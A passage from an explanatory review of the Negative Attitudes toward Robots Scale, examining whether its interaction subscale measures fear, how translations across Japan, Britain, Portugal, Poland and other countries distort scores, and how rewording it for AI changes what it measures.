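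The subscale shares only about 7 percent of its variation with trait anxiety, so it isn't just measuring general anxiety. It could still measure fear of interacting with robots, because fears of particular things often occur in people who are otherwise calm. The correlations with both kinds of anxiety were higher among women (0.33 for state and 0.28 for trait anxiety) than among men (0.18 and 0.19), but differences of this size could well be due to chance.

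The result for communication apprehension is more awkward, because the NARS was supposed to include it as one of its two components. Nomura and colleagues suggest that most people had no settled idea of what talking robots did, so their attitudes toward robots were not yet connected to how they felt about conversation. A simpler explanation is that only one of the subscale's six statements is about talking. Either way, a high score on the interaction subscale in 2006 did not indicate that someone was shy.

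### Meeting Robovie

Nomura's group also tested whether people with high scores keep away from a real robot. In the first experiment, in 2003, 53 students met Robovie, a wheeled humanoid 120 centimetres tall. Students with high scores took longer to speak to it than those with low scores (6.5 seconds against 5.2), but did not stand farther away or take longer to touch it. Nomura and colleagues later noted that no regression predicting behaviour from the whole range of scores was statistically significant in this experiment.

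The December 2005 experiment went as follows:

1. A student filled in the questionnaires, was told to talk to the robot, and went into the room alone.
2. After the student spoke, or after 30 seconds of silence, Robovie asked for one thing that had happened recently.
3. After the student answered, or after another 30 seconds, Robovie said "Touch me".
4. The session ended when the student touched the robot or 30 seconds had passed.

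From the video recordings, the researchers measured how far away the student first stood and how long the student took to speak, answer the question and touch the robot. Interaction scores predicted only the delay before speaking. The standardised coefficient was 0.36, so a student who scored one standard deviation higher (about 3.6 points) took about a third of a standard deviation longer to speak, or around 3 seconds, judging from the spread of the delays. Scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in delay.

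Three seconds of silence is noticeable in a conversation, but the result is fragile. It came entirely from the 22 men, whose correlation coefficient was 0.65. The men took 7.2 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 10.5. Since nobody can take less than zero seconds, a spread that large means a few men took far longer than the rest, and the correlation may depend on them. The women's delays varied much less, and only 15 women had a recorded delay. With so few people, a correlation must reach about 0.51 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link among women. The result is therefore weak evidence that fear affects men's behaviour but not women's.

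The number of analyses is another problem. The researchers tested whether each of three subscales predicted each of four behaviours in the whole sample, in men and in women. That makes 36 possible links, and nearly two would be expected to appear significant by chance even if none were real. Some of the other links are hard to explain. For example, students who worried more about robots' influence on society touched Robovie sooner. Anyone who interprets the delay in speaking as fear should also be able to explain this result.

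#### Talking about feelings

The researchers also looked at what students told the robot. They expected those with high interaction scores to avoid talking about their feelings, since people who are uncomfortable in a conversation tend to keep it impersonal. The 2003 experiment had partly supported this. In 2005, however, the 21 students who mentioned their emotions scored higher on the interaction subscale than the 17 who didn't, averaging about 14.1 against 11.9, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

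Nomura and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but suggest that anxious people may have talked about themselves to fill an uncomfortable silence. This is plausible, since nervous people sometimes chatter. But if fear can lead people to say either little or a lot about their feelings, the content of the conversation can't test whether the subscale measures fear. The difference may also be due to chance, since the two experiments had opposite results.

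#### Adding the anxiety scale

In *Prediction of Human Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Using Psychological Scales*, Nomura, Kanda and colleagues (2008) used the NARS and the Robot Anxiety Scale to predict how people behave when they meet a robot, greet it, talk about themselves and touch it. They reported that attitudes and emotions were both related to avoidance, and that these relationships seemed to differ by gender.

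*Exploration of Factors Influencing Social Acceptance of Robots* (Nomura, 2009), a later review in Japanese, reprints the main results. Among 22 men, anxiety about discourse with robots (coefficient 0.53) and the NARS interaction subscale (0.50) predicted the delay before speaking. Together with the four other subscales in the analysis, they accounted for 47 percent of the variation in delay, compared with 29 percent for the NARS alone in the earlier report.

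This is probably the 2005 experiment reported again, rather than a replication. Both papers report the same number of men and, for women, the same coefficient (0.526) for the emotion subscale as a predictor of how long they took to answer the robot. The two papers should not count as separate evidence that high scorers hesitate.

The combined analysis does address a new question: whether the interaction subscale measures anything that the Robot Anxiety Scale doesn't. Each predicted the delay with the other held constant. This would happen if the subscale measured an attitude separate from anxiety and both slowed people down, but it would also happen if the two scales were imperfect measures of the same fear. Each would then contain errors that the other partly corrects, much as two inaccurate thermometers together give a better idea of the temperature than one does.

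The analysis also used six predictors for 22 men, fewer than four men per predictor. A similar analysis of 15 women gave a coefficient of −0.93 for the social-influence subscale, meaning that women who worried more about robots' influence on society stood much closer to the robot. Such a large and strange effect suggests that the model fits the quirks of a few individuals. The men's results come from the same kind of analysis, so they deserve similar caution.

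### Other robots

#### The British living room

Experiments outside Nomura's group are more useful as independent evidence. In the British study, Syrdal and colleagues set up a seminar room as a living room. Each of the 28 participants had two sessions there, moving around a wheeled robot and having it bring them a pen. In one session, the robot took straight paths, moved fast and treated the person as an obstacle. In the other, it slowed down near the person, said "After you", and waited for the person to look for the pen.

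After each session, participants rated how comfortable they had been in four situations and how much they had enjoyed it. The researchers had regrouped the NARS statements, and their "actual interactions" subscale was based mainly on statements about feeling nervous in front of a robot and uneasy about a job with robots. People who scored higher on this subscale were less comfortable being close to either robot, and less comfortable approaching it or having it approach them. They also enjoyed the polite robot less and felt less comfortable moving around the room with it. These six correlations ranged from 0.39 to 0.47.

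Syrdal and colleagues ran many tests, but six of the ten correlations between this subscale and people's ratings of their experience were significant, well above the one that chance would produce in every two such studies. The ten ratings overlap, so they don't count as ten separate confirmations. The correlations with the robot's supposed personality are much less convincing. In the researchers' tables, 15 of 128 were significant, and chance alone would account for about six.

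Oddly, people with higher scores reacted badly in more ways to the robot designed to be considerate. They also thought it was less predictable and less considerate. Syrdal and colleagues suggest that its moving camera and its habit of waiting made it seem more like an independent agent, which wary people might dislike. The researchers linked the subscale to robot anxiety because its statements concern anxieties about actual encounters. However, someone who dislikes robots without fearing them would also give low ratings for enjoyment, and might well do the same for comfort.

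#### Building things with iCub

In *Towards engagement models that consider individual factors in HRI* (Ivaldi, Lefort and colleagues, 2015), 56 French adults worked with iCub, a humanoid robot the size of a four-year-old, to tape paper rolls together. They had to take hold of its forearms and guide them. They had filled in the NARS well in advance, so nervousness in the waiting room could not have influenced their answers, whereas it could have in Nomura's experiment.

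People with higher interaction scores spent less time looking at the robot's face (*r* = −0.31) and more time looking at its hands (*r* = 0.38). The paper labels these figures *r*², but a square cannot be negative, so they must be correlations. Interaction scores were not significantly related to how often or how long people talked to the robot.

People may watch a robot's hands out of fear, since the hands could hurt them, or because they are concentrating on the task, which took place at the hands. On average, they looked there for 162 of the 246 seconds the task took. Ivaldi and colleagues leave open whether people avoided the face out of anxiety or because they rejected the robot as a social partner. The pattern was nearly the same for the social-influence subscale, with correlations of −0.33 and 0.33, so the behaviour wasn't specific to people who expected to be nervous.

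Few participants reported being afraid. On a scale from 1 to 7, they averaged 2.4 for having been afraid to touch the robot's hands and 6.0 for agreeing that the robot was not threatening. This surprised the researchers, who had expected beginners to be anxious. Most participants said that a short safety demonstration had reassured them. Because participants reported so little fear, the experiment provides little evidence about whether the subscale identifies fearful people, but it suggests that a demonstration can make a first meeting easier.

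#### A robot that pats people's hands

Hoffmann and Krämer used both the NARS and the Robot Anxiety Scale in an experiment where NAO, a small humanoid robot, gave students advice about their studies. It also patted half of the students on the hand four times without warning. The interaction subscale and two parts of the anxiety scale correlated with several later ratings, but taking them into account did not change the results for touch.

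No student pulled their hand away, and those who received pats smiled or laughed on 55 of the 96 occasions, compared with 26 in the other group. However, the researchers had told students to keep their hand still because it was supposedly on a sensor, which made it harder to withdraw. They also excluded one woman who strongly avoided touch, had a more negative attitude toward robots beforehand and rated the encounter worse. This made sense for a study of touch, but it removed the sort of person for whom the subscale might have predicted a strong reaction.

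#### A robot in virtual reality

*Point of View* (Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison between dislike and fear. Twenty-four people wearing virtual-reality headsets watched a service robot drive past a group of pedestrians, sometimes from above and sometimes from a pedestrian's viewpoint. After each run, they rated how warm, trustworthy, likeable and friendly the robot was, and how scary, creepy, uncanny and weird. The researchers called the first set of ratings sociability and the second disturbance.

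Higher interaction scores strongly predicted lower ratings of the robot's sociability (*r* = −0.62). A person who scored five points higher on the subscale rated the robot about three quarters of a point less sociable on a seven-point scale. Neither of the other NARS subscales significantly predicted sociability. But interaction scores had almost no relationship with disturbance (0.09).

If the subscale measured fear, we would expect the opposite, with high scorers finding the robot scarier but not necessarily less friendly. Agrawal and colleagues call the subscale a measure of "situational anxiety", but dislike of robots, or low expectations of them as company, would explain their results at least as well.

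This may not be a refutation, because the robot was virtual and couldn't hurt anyone, and most people found it only slightly disturbing. The disturbance ratings were still of some use, since they rose significantly when people saw the robot pass close by. The small sample is a bigger limitation. The 95 percent interval for the correlation with disturbance runs from about −0.33 to 0.47, so the study could have missed a moderate link with fear. The correlations for the other two subscales, both around −0.32, also lie within the interval for the interaction subscale, so the study cannot establish that the interaction subscale predicts better than the others, only that its correlation was the one that reached significance.

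#### A robot handing out clues

Chen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *POIROT*, used a robot to run a murder mystery game. They randomly assigned groups of six to receive clues either on cards, which the robot drove up and handed to each player, or on a tablet. The clues were the same. Among the 67 people who completed the study, neither method was better on average. But people with high total NARS scores were less immersed in the story if the robot handed them cards than if they used the tablet. Chen and colleagues attribute this to anxiety about a robot coming close, and describe the tablet as a buffer.

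Players were randomly assigned to cards or tablets, so this design can test how the robot's approach affects wary people, which a correlation alone cannot. The details fit the anxiety explanation less well. If fear were responsible, immersion should fall as NARS scores rise among players who received cards, and stay about the same among those with tablets. The regression results imply that for each additional point on the NARS, immersion fell by only 0.24 points with cards but rose by 1.03 with tablets. Most of the gap therefore came from wary people being unusually immersed with the tablet. Handing out the cards also took four to five minutes, compared with about three seconds for the tablet, and players complained about the slow robot and its voice. Chen and colleagues used the total NARS score, so the result cannot be attributed to the interaction subscale.

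### How much of the evidence holds up

Small studies exaggerate the effects they detect, because only a large correlation can be statistically significant in a small group. The table shows the size of each correlation behind the main results, ignoring its direction, and the smallest correlation that would have been significant with the same number of people.

| Experiment | People | Correlation | Smallest significant correlation |
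|---|---|---|---|
| Delay in speaking to Robovie, 2005 | 37 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Comfort and enjoyment in the British living room | 28 | 0.39 to 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Looking at iCub's face and hands | 56 | 0.31 and 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Sociability of the virtual robot | 24 | 0.62 | 0.40 |

Most of the correlations are only slightly above the minimum for statistical significance. If each true correlation were about 0.25, some studies like these would find no significant result and get little attention, and the rest would report correlations similar to those in the table. A study needs about 85 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, and none of these experiments had that many.

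The specific behavioural findings are hard to rely on. The delay in speaking appeared in both Robovie experiments, but the first difference was only 1.3 seconds and the second was based on 22 men. The subscale did not reliably predict how far from a robot people stood or how soon they touched it, although we would most expect fear to affect those behaviours. The gender differences come from groups of 15 to 22 people, and nobody has a good explanation for why men would show unease by speaking late and women would show it in some other way.

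Two broader findings are more credible. First, people with high interaction scores tend to respond less favourably when they encounter a robot, whether researchers ask about comfort, enjoyment or friendliness. Studies in different countries and with different robots have found this, including some by researchers who did not help develop the scale. Second, the classroom survey of over 350 students found that the interaction subscale is more closely related to anxiety than the other NARS subscales are.

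The interaction subscale is best interpreted as measuring negative expectations about dealing with robots, including nervousness. The first premise of the argument about fear and AI is therefore only partly correct. A higher group average probably means somewhat more fear, but it could also mean more dislike or disapproval. An individual's high score is a reason to ask what the person is uneasy about, since the score alone cannot distinguish someone who would be afraid of a robot from someone who would rather not have one around.

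## Whether scores can be compared across languages and countries

In Japanese, one of the six interaction statements reads roughly, "Just hearing the word 'robot' makes me feel like giving up." The standard English version is "The word 'robot' means nothing to me." Someone terrified of robots could strongly agree with the Japanese statement, scoring 5, but strongly disagree with the English one, scoring 1, because the word means a great deal to them.

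The second premise of the argument about fear and AI depends partly on such cases, because the statements must still measure fear after they are translated. If they don't, two countries' average scores may differ only because of the translation.

### What changed in translation

The German, French and Spanish versions that Bartneck collected have the same fault as the English one. People who agree with the Chinese version find the word "robot" unclear, so the statement is something like a vocabulary question.

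The statement about operating a robot in front of others changed too. The Japanese original is about shame, with the respondent expecting to make a fool of himself, while the English version is about nervousness. The two often go together, but a person might expect to embarrass himself and not mind, or feel nervous despite operating the robot well.

Smaller changes in wording make a statement easier or harder to agree with. In the English version, respondents rate whether they would feel "paranoid" talking with a robot. The Polish version, which Pochwatko, Giger and colleagues (2015) tested in *Polish Version of the Negative Attitude Toward Robots Scale (NARS-PL)*, uses "strange" instead. Many people who would never call themselves paranoid might admit to feeling strange. The Spanish statement about children begins "I am aware that" instead of "I am concerned that", so it presents robots'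 bad influence as a fact.

Bartneck's group checked its work by back-translation. Answering a question about the German version, Bartneck explained that one person translated the Japanese, another translated the result back, and the group judged whether it was close enough to the original. This should have caught "means nothing to me", but perhaps the checkers thought it was close enough.

Back-translation cannot detect errors in the source text. The Portuguese and Polish teams both worked from the English version. A Portuguese sentence that translates back into "The word 'robot' means nothing to me" therefore passes the check, although it has little to do with the Japanese original.

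### How the statements regrouped

The mistranslated statement performed poorly in several countries. Syrdal and colleagues dropped it from their analysis of 28 people in Britain, and teams in Portugal, Poland and Turkey later did the same. The British team also dropped the statements about operating a robot in front of others and about robots dominating society. The remaining 11 statements had an alpha of 0.80 and formed three new groups, which the team named future/social influence, relational attitudes, and actual interactions. With only two people per original statement, this grouping could easily be due to chance, and Syrdal and colleagues call it tentative.

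The Portuguese validation is much stronger. Piçarra (2014), in *Predicting intention to work with social robots*, a doctoral thesis, describes the studies behind a paper that he and three colleagues published in 2015. It went as follows:

1. A sample of 300 people rated all 14 statements, and Piçarra looked for the three Japanese groups. The resulting groups had no coherent themes, and one had an alpha of only 0.43.
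2. He removed the statements about the word "robot" and about robots dominating society, because they had little in common with the rest. The other 12 formed two groups.
3. He tested the two groups on a sample of 536. The fit was poor at first (RMSEA 0.091) but became acceptable (0.065) after he allowed two pairs of similar statements to be more closely related than the model implied.

Piçarra named the two subscales negative attitudes toward interaction with robots (NATIR) and negative attitudes toward robots with human traits (NARHT). Pochwatko and colleagues found two similar subscales in Poland. The table shows where the original interaction statements, and three others grouped with them in at least one country, appear in the different versions.

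| Statement, in short | Japan | Britain | Portugal | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneasy about a job using robots | Interaction | Actual interactions | NATIR | NATIR |
| Very nervous standing in front of a robot | Interaction | Actual interactions | NATIR | NATIR |
| Nervous operating a robot in front of others | Interaction | Dropped | NATIR | NATIR |
| Paranoid talking with a robot | Interaction | Relational attitudes | NATIR | NATIR |
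| Hates the idea of machines making judgements | Interaction | Future/social influence | NARHT | NARHT |
| The word "robot" means nothing | Interaction | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| Something bad might happen if people depend on robots | Social influence | Future/social influence | NATIR | NATIR |
| Bad influence on children | Social influence | Future/social influence | NATIR | NATIR |
| Relaxed talking with robots | Emotion | Relational attitudes | NARHT | NATIR |

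Only the statements about having a job with robots and standing in front of one belong to the interaction group in all four countries. These statements may be the most reliable part of the subscale.

NATIR is in some ways a better measure of fear than the original subscale. It keeps all four statements about nervousness and drops the mistranslated one and the one about machines making judgements. However, it adds two statements about what robots might do to children and to people who depend on robots. A parent at ease around robots but worried about both would get a raised NATIR score. In a separate Portuguese sample of 107 people, favourable NATIR scores correlated at 0.41 with thinking that technology has good consequences, but only at 0.22 with finding technology easy. The difference could be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if NATIR partly measured views about society.

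The Polish result is weaker than an independent confirmation of the Portuguese one, because Giger and Pochwatko worked on both validations and the Polish team removed the same two statements partly to match the Portuguese version. The Polish team also did not run a confirmatory analysis. Their paper reports that the same statements make up the subscales in both countries, but its table puts "I would feel relaxed talking with robots" in NATIR for Poland and in NARHT for Portugal. All 213 Polish participants had just watched a film of one of three robots, and 49 of them were professionals, mostly robotics engineers.

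#### Two subscales or three

Other teams kept three subscales. In *Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale* (2018), Erebak and Turgut reported an acceptable fit for 304 students in Istanbul (RMSEA 0.078) after removing the statement about the word "robot". A Chinese version described in *Heterogeneity of Attitudes toward Robots in Healthcare among the Chinese Public* keeps all 14 statements in their original groups.

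Piçarra offers two reasons why the Portuguese answers grouped differently. Japanese people may have more detailed ideas about robots and so treat robots' influence on society as a separate topic. The Portuguese samples also included many working adults, whereas most earlier ones were students. Both reasons are plausible, but the choice of analysis may matter as much. Piçarra's confirmatory analysis tested only a two-group model, and Erebak and Turgut's tested only a three-group model. Each found a tolerable fit after some adjustment, so both models might fit in both countries.

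Culture may also explain less about the dropped statements than researchers have assumed. Syrdal and colleagues suggest that the three statements they removed depend on something specific to Japan, and Piçarra points out that Portuguese people place robots in a vague, distant future. This could well explain why the statement about robots dominating society did not fit. But the statement about the word "robot" no longer expresses any feeling about robots, which alone would make it unrelated to the others.

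An "interaction" score can be based on different statements in different papers. The score uses six statements in Japan, five in Turkey and seven in Poland. *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, a study of French speakers, uses the British group names and bases its interaction score on only three statements. The Portuguese and Polish versions also have seven answer options instead of five. Piçarra reversed the scoring so that high scores mean favourable attitudes, and the Polish results make sense only if Pochwatko and colleagues did the same.

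### Measurement invariance

A single badly translated statement can be enough to break measurement invariance, so that equal scores no longer stand for equal fear. Suppose that a group in Osaka and a group in Leeds have an average fear of 2 on an imaginary scale from 0 to 4. For each statement, the average answer is:

answer = starting level + loading × fear

A statement's starting level is how strongly people with no fear agree with it, and its loading is how much agreement rises with fear. In this example, five of the six interaction statements have the same starting level and loading in both cities, and the one about the word "robot" differs.

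| | Osaka | Leeds |
|---|---|---|
| Each of five statements | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 |
| The word "robot" | 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 | 3 + 0 × 2 = 3 |
| Total for six statements | 11.5 | 13 |

The Leeds group scores 1.5 points higher, although it is no more afraid. If scores in each city had a standard deviation of 4, roughly as they do among Japanese students, 100 people per group would be enough to make this gap statistically significant. A larger sample would only make researchers more confident in the wrong conclusion that the Leeds group is more afraid. Subtracting 1.5 points from every British score would not correct this, because the gap changes with the level of fear. In two groups with an average fear of 4, the totals would be 17 and 18, a gap of only 1 point.

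Researchers usually test for invariance in steps, each of which allows a further kind of comparison:

- They check that the same statements belong together in both groups (configural invariance). Without this, the subscales may not measure the same thing at all.
- They require the loadings to be equal and check whether the model fits much worse (metric invariance). If it doesn't, they can compare how strongly fear is related to something else, such as willingness to work with robots.
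- They also require the starting levels to be equal (scalar invariance). Only then can they compare average scores.

The different groupings in Japan, Portugal and Poland suggest that the NARS might already fail at the configural step, but separate analyses in each country can't settle this. Settling it would take a single analysis of the answers from all the countries being compared. Vagnetti and colleagues, who searched the literature in mid-2023, found no invariance test for the NARS. Only one of the 27 questionnaires they reviewed had such a test, and it compared boys with girls.

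Xia and LeTendre studied American and international students. A confirmatory factor analysis supported the scale's three original subscales, and the two groups answered differently. But a model can fit the whole sample reasonably well even if students with the same attitude rate some statements differently depending on their group, so the different answers don't establish that the groups differed in attitude.

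These problems matter less within one country, where everyone reads the same sentences. A Polish researcher can still use NATIR to test whether people with more negative expectations are less willing to work with robots, because a statement that is too easy to agree with raises everybody's score. The second premise is reasonable for ranking people who answer the same version, insofar as the original scale measures fear. There is no good evidence for it when researchers compare average levels of fear between two countries.

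### Comparing countries anyway

Researchers began comparing countries before anyone had studied most of these problems. For *A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots*, Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues (2005) gave the scale to 53 Japanese people, 24 Dutch people and 19 Chinese people living in the Netherlands. The groups differed significantly only on the social influence of robots, which worried the Japanese more. Nationality accounted for about 9 percent of the variation in those scores.

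The larger study, of 467 people in seven countries, had different results. About half of the participants came from online communities for Sony's robot dog Aibo. The averages below are per statement, on a scale from 1 to 5, where higher numbers mean more negative attitudes.

| Country | People | From Aibo communities | Interaction | Social influence | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 59 | 63% | 1.49 | 2.32 | 2.77 |
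| United Kingdom | 58 | 50% | 1.67 | 2.71 | 2.62 |
| Japan | 135 | 60% | 1.75 | 2.63 | 2.84 |
| Netherlands | 41 | 32% | 2.05 | 2.61 | 2.71 |
| Germany | 109 | 38% | 2.10 | 2.94 | 2.49 |
| China | 44 | 55% | 2.17 | 2.83 | 2.60 |
| Mexico | 21 | 24% | 3.64 | 3.09 | 2.30 |

Bartneck and colleagues concluded that Japanese people were concerned about robots' impact on society, and especially about robots and emotions. Their averages only partly support this. Japan had the highest emotion score, but only its difference from Germany was significant. Japan was among the less worried countries on social influence, and was significantly less worried than Germany.

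Membership in Aibo communities may also explain some of the differences in the table. Members had less negative attitudes, and they made up at least half of the respondents in each of the three countries with the lowest interaction scores. Bartneck and colleagues still found differences between countries after accounting for membership in their main analysis, but the averages in the table appear not to be adjusted for it. The Mexican result comes from only 21 people, and the researchers advise caution about it.

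The choice of respondents also matters a lot. The Japanese average for interaction in the table corresponds to 10.5 points on the six statements, whereas the Japanese students Nomura's group surveyed in 2005 and 2006 averaged about 13.3. This gap is wider than the gap between Japan and any other country in the table except Mexico.

The paper's figures also conflict. A second table gives American interaction averages of 2.04 for Aibo community members and 1.57 for everyone else, but two groups with those averages cannot have a combined average of 1.49. The reported alphas, 0.79, 0.66 and 0.60, are for all seven countries together, so they don't show whether the scale worked equally well in each.

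People in different countries may also imagine different robots. When Piçarra asked 212 Portuguese people what the word "robot" brought to mind, they wrote "machine" 100 times and "humanoid" 8 times. About seven in ten of the Japanese students had pictured a humanoid. The two studies asked different questions, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that people would be rating different things even if the translation were perfect.

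#### Answers and reaction times

*A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (Diana, Kawahara and colleagues, 2022) combined the NARS with a measure that doesn't depend on what people are willing to say about robots. In two online experiments, Dutch and Japanese participants completed the NARS and then an Implicit Association Test. In the test, they used two keys to sort pictures of robots and humans, and words with good or bad meanings. In some rounds "robot" shared a key with "bad", and in others with "good". People who sort faster when robots and bad words share a key presumably associate the two more closely.

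On this test, both nationalities slightly preferred humans to robots, and there was no significant difference between them. On the NARS, the Dutch were more negative, but about different things in each experiment. Together with the earlier studies, this makes four comparisons of the same two countries:

| Study | Dutch | Japanese | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartneck and colleagues, 2005 | 24 | 53 | Japanese more negative on social influence |
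| Bartneck and colleagues, 2007 | 41 | 135 | None |
| Diana and colleagues, experiment 1 | 80 | 84 | Dutch more negative on emotion |
| Diana and colleagues, experiment 2 | 78 | 78 | Dutch more negative on interaction |

A stable national difference in fear of interaction should have appeared in more than one of the four attempts. The samples varied, though. The Dutch participants in Diana and colleagues' first experiment averaged about 20 years old and the Japanese about 26, while both groups in the second were in their early forties. In the second experiment, the subscale scores are also inconsistent with the totals, which were almost identical (36.1 and 36.3) even though the Dutch scored 2.5 points higher on interaction and about the same on the other two subscales.

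Dutch participants with higher interaction scores also had a stronger preference for humans on the sorting test (*r* = 0.31), but the two measures were unrelated among Japanese participants (*r* = −0.07). With around 160 people from each country, a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. One possible explanation is that the questionnaire measures something different in each language, which would be a failure of invariance.

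Diana and colleagues suggest two other explanations. Japanese participants may have given the answers they thought appropriate in a country that considers itself friendly to robots, or they may have pictured robots quite unlike those in the test. The test could also be flawed, since it compares robots with humans, and a person can prefer humans without disliking robots.

### Are Japanese people unusually fond of robots?

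The belief that Japanese people are especially positive about robots has several sources. Japan makes a large share of the world's robots, and its comics have robot heroes such as Astro Boy. Some writers also point to Shinto, in which objects can have souls, or to Buddhism and Confucianism. None of this is direct evidence of how ordinary Japanese people would feel about interacting with a robot.

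The NARS results give the belief little support. Americans, not Japanese, had the lowest interaction scores in the seven-country study, and the comparisons with the Dutch conflict. Other research is also mixed. Diana and colleagues cite a study by MacDorman and colleagues in which Japanese participants reported warmer feelings toward robots than Americans did, but both groups preferred humans to a similar degree on the association test.

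Researchers have used familiarity with robots to explain opposite results. In 2005, Bartneck and colleagues suggested that Japanese people worried more because they saw so many robots and knew their limits, whereas Diana and colleagues suggest that seeing robots often has made Japanese people more comfortable interacting with them. Familiarity could have both effects, but because it can explain either result, neither result is evidence for it. To test the explanation, researchers would have to measure how much contact each person has had with robots, which neither study did.

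Syrdal and colleagues recommend examining how well the scores explain people's behaviour and related attitudes within each country, rather than comparing countries' averages. This avoids mistaking the effect of a badly translated sentence for a national trait.

The results don't show that Japanese people dislike robots either. Their average interaction scores were well below the midpoint in both the seven-country study and the second Dutch-Japanese experiment, as were those of every other nationality except the 21 Mexicans. Most of the supposed national differences are therefore slight differences in how strongly people disagree with the statements about being uneasy around robots.

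## Rewording the scale from robots to AI

Researchers usually make an AI version of the NARS by keeping the statements and replacing "robot" with "artificial intelligence". This is quick and seems to let them build on twenty years of work on robots. It also assumes that statements about a machine with a body still make sense and bring up the same feeling when they are about a program.

A Japanese and Swedish team made an early AI version in 2020 because they could find no trustworthy measure of attitudes toward AI. Koga, Persson and Laaksoharju (2022), in *AI人工物に対する意識と個人の心理的態度の関係*, judged that 11 of the 14 statements needed only the word "robot" replaced, and adjusted the other three. They gave the reworded scale to 1,818 people in Japan and 137 in Sweden, choosing many of them for their likely interest in AI.

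### The six interaction statements

The table shows how the six statements of the interaction subscale fare when the machine is a chatbot.

| Statement, in short | With a chatbot in mind |
|---|---|
| Uneasy about a job that required using robots | Makes sense, and many people already have such a job |
| The word "robot" means nothing | Makes sense, but expresses no fear |
| Nervous operating a robot in front of others | Possible, for example with a colleague watching the screen |
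| Hates the idea of robots or AI making judgements | Hardly changes, because it already mentions AI |
| Very nervous just standing in front of a robot | Has no clear counterpart |
| Paranoid talking with a robot | Makes sense for typed or spoken conversation |

Of the four statements about nervousness, the one about a job carries over best to AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Attitudes Inventory (AIAI)*, Krägeloh, Melekhov and colleagues (2024) asked Americans how much they agreed that having to use AI in a job would make them uneasy. However, people may have different reasons for agreeing when the statement is about AI rather than robots. A warehouse worker may be afraid that a robot will hit him, while a copywriter may expect AI to replace her, or dislike signing texts she didn't write.

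The statement about standing in front of a robot is the hardest to adapt to AI. Koga and colleagues replaced it with one about feeling tense just from being near an AI device. Anyone who carries a smartphone is near one all day, so a person who agrees either has an unusual fear or is picturing some other device. The rewording is a serious loss because the original was the only one of the six statements in which the robot was the sole reason to be nervous.

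Two other statements changed their subject in the Japanese AI version. Nervousness about operating a robot in front of others became unease about using AI that might affect others. The original Japanese statement was about embarrassment, but a conscientious doctor who is never embarrassed could agree with the new one. The statement about conversation changed more. In the original Japanese, respondents rate whether talking with a robot would put them very much on edge. The English translation uses "paranoid" instead of "very much on edge". The Japanese AI version leaves out conversation and has respondents rate whether using an AI device would make them "morbid".

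The mistranslated statement about the word "robot" was also translated back into Japanese. The AI version reads, in Japanese, "The word AI means nothing to me" and loses the original feeling of giving up, even though Koga and colleagues print the original list in the same paper.

The team's factor analysis of the Japanese answers suggests that the statements in the interaction subscale do not form a single group. Only those about being near an AI device and about feeling paranoid or "morbid" clearly grouped together, along with the statement about AI's bad influence on children. The statements about a job, about affecting others and about AI's judgements were split between groups, and the one about the word "AI" shared only 11 percent of its variation with the groups. The team kept eight of the 14 statements, and alpha in Japan fell from 0.79 to 0.64. They dropped any statement with a loading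 of 0.2 or more on a second factor. This rule was strict, and a more lenient analysis might have kept more of the statements.

### Different versions under similar names

#### The Polish version

Sikorski and colleagues created the NARS-AI-PL by replacing "robot" with "AI" in the Polish NARS and dropping the statement about standing in front of a robot. Going by the Polish grouping, this leaves six statements in the interaction subscale, NATIR. Three are about unease at having a job that involves AI, using it in front of others and talking with it. A fourth is about feeling relaxed when talking with it. The other two are about depending on AI too much and about its influence on children.

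Sikorski and colleagues interpret this subscale as emotional discomfort and fear of interaction with AI, but a third of it is societal worry. Take the translator who chats with AI all day and her brother who hands the phone to someone else. The Polish NARS has seven answer options, and they might answer like this:

| Statement, in short | Translator | Brother |
|---|---|---|
| Uneasy about a job with AI | 1 | 3 |
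| Nervous using AI in front of others | 1 | 4 |
| Feels strange talking with AI | 1 | 5 |
| Relaxed talking with AI (reversed) | 1 | 4 |
| Something bad might happen if people depend on AI | 7 | 1 |
| Bad influence on children | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 18 |

Only the brother has any fear of interaction, but their scores are the same.

#### "A robot or AI"

*When self-control is no longer a protective factor* (Long, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used an 11-statement version with 179 students, 76 pilots and 34 flight instructors. This version keeps the statement that Sikorski and colleagues dropped, as "I feel very nervous standing in front of a robot or AI". A person could agree with this statement if they were afraid of robots but comfortable with chatbots, or the reverse.

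*The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) criticises an earlier four-item measure of fear that also mixed robots with AI, and argues that researchers should first distinguish them. It accepts that people may judge the two together, especially when robots seem autonomous. To address this problem in *Born to Fear the Machine?*, researchers first used pictures to explain that "AI agents" include both robots and voice assistants, then used separate questionnaires for robots and for AI.

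Long and colleagues combine the answers to all 11 statements into one score, which covers overreliance, distrust of AI's judgement, social consequences and tension. On a scale from 1 to 7, students averaged 3.35, pilots 3.86 and flight instructors 4.16. The pilots' higher score could mean that they fear AI more than students do, but Long and colleagues suggest that it may instead reflect prudence, because pilots are responsible for safety. The researchers measured neither anxiety nor prudence, so they cannot tell which explanation is right. Comparing the groups on the statements about tension alone would have been a useful first check.

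They also cite two studies as evidence that the NARS is valid for AI, but those studies introduced other questionnaires.

#### Voice assistants, chatbots and avatars

In *When Even a Robot Tutor Zooms* (Kanero, Tunalı and colleagues, 2021), 100 Turkish speakers learned eight English words over video calls. Half had the robot NAO as their tutor, and half had only a voice, with sound waves on the screen. The first group answered the Turkish NARS about robots. For the second, the researchers replaced "robot" with "voice assistant". The item about feeling nervous in front of a robot makes slightly more sense when reworded for voice assistants than for AI in general, because people can stand in front of a smart speaker. Still, it is hard to imagine feeling nervous in front of the sound waves these participants saw.

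The two groups learned the words equally well. Negative attitudes predicted poorer learning in the group with the robot tutor, the only group for which Kanero and colleagues report this link. This could mean that the reworded scale measures something less relevant to learning, or that attitudes toward voice assistants matter less. With 50 people per group, the difference could also be due to chance.

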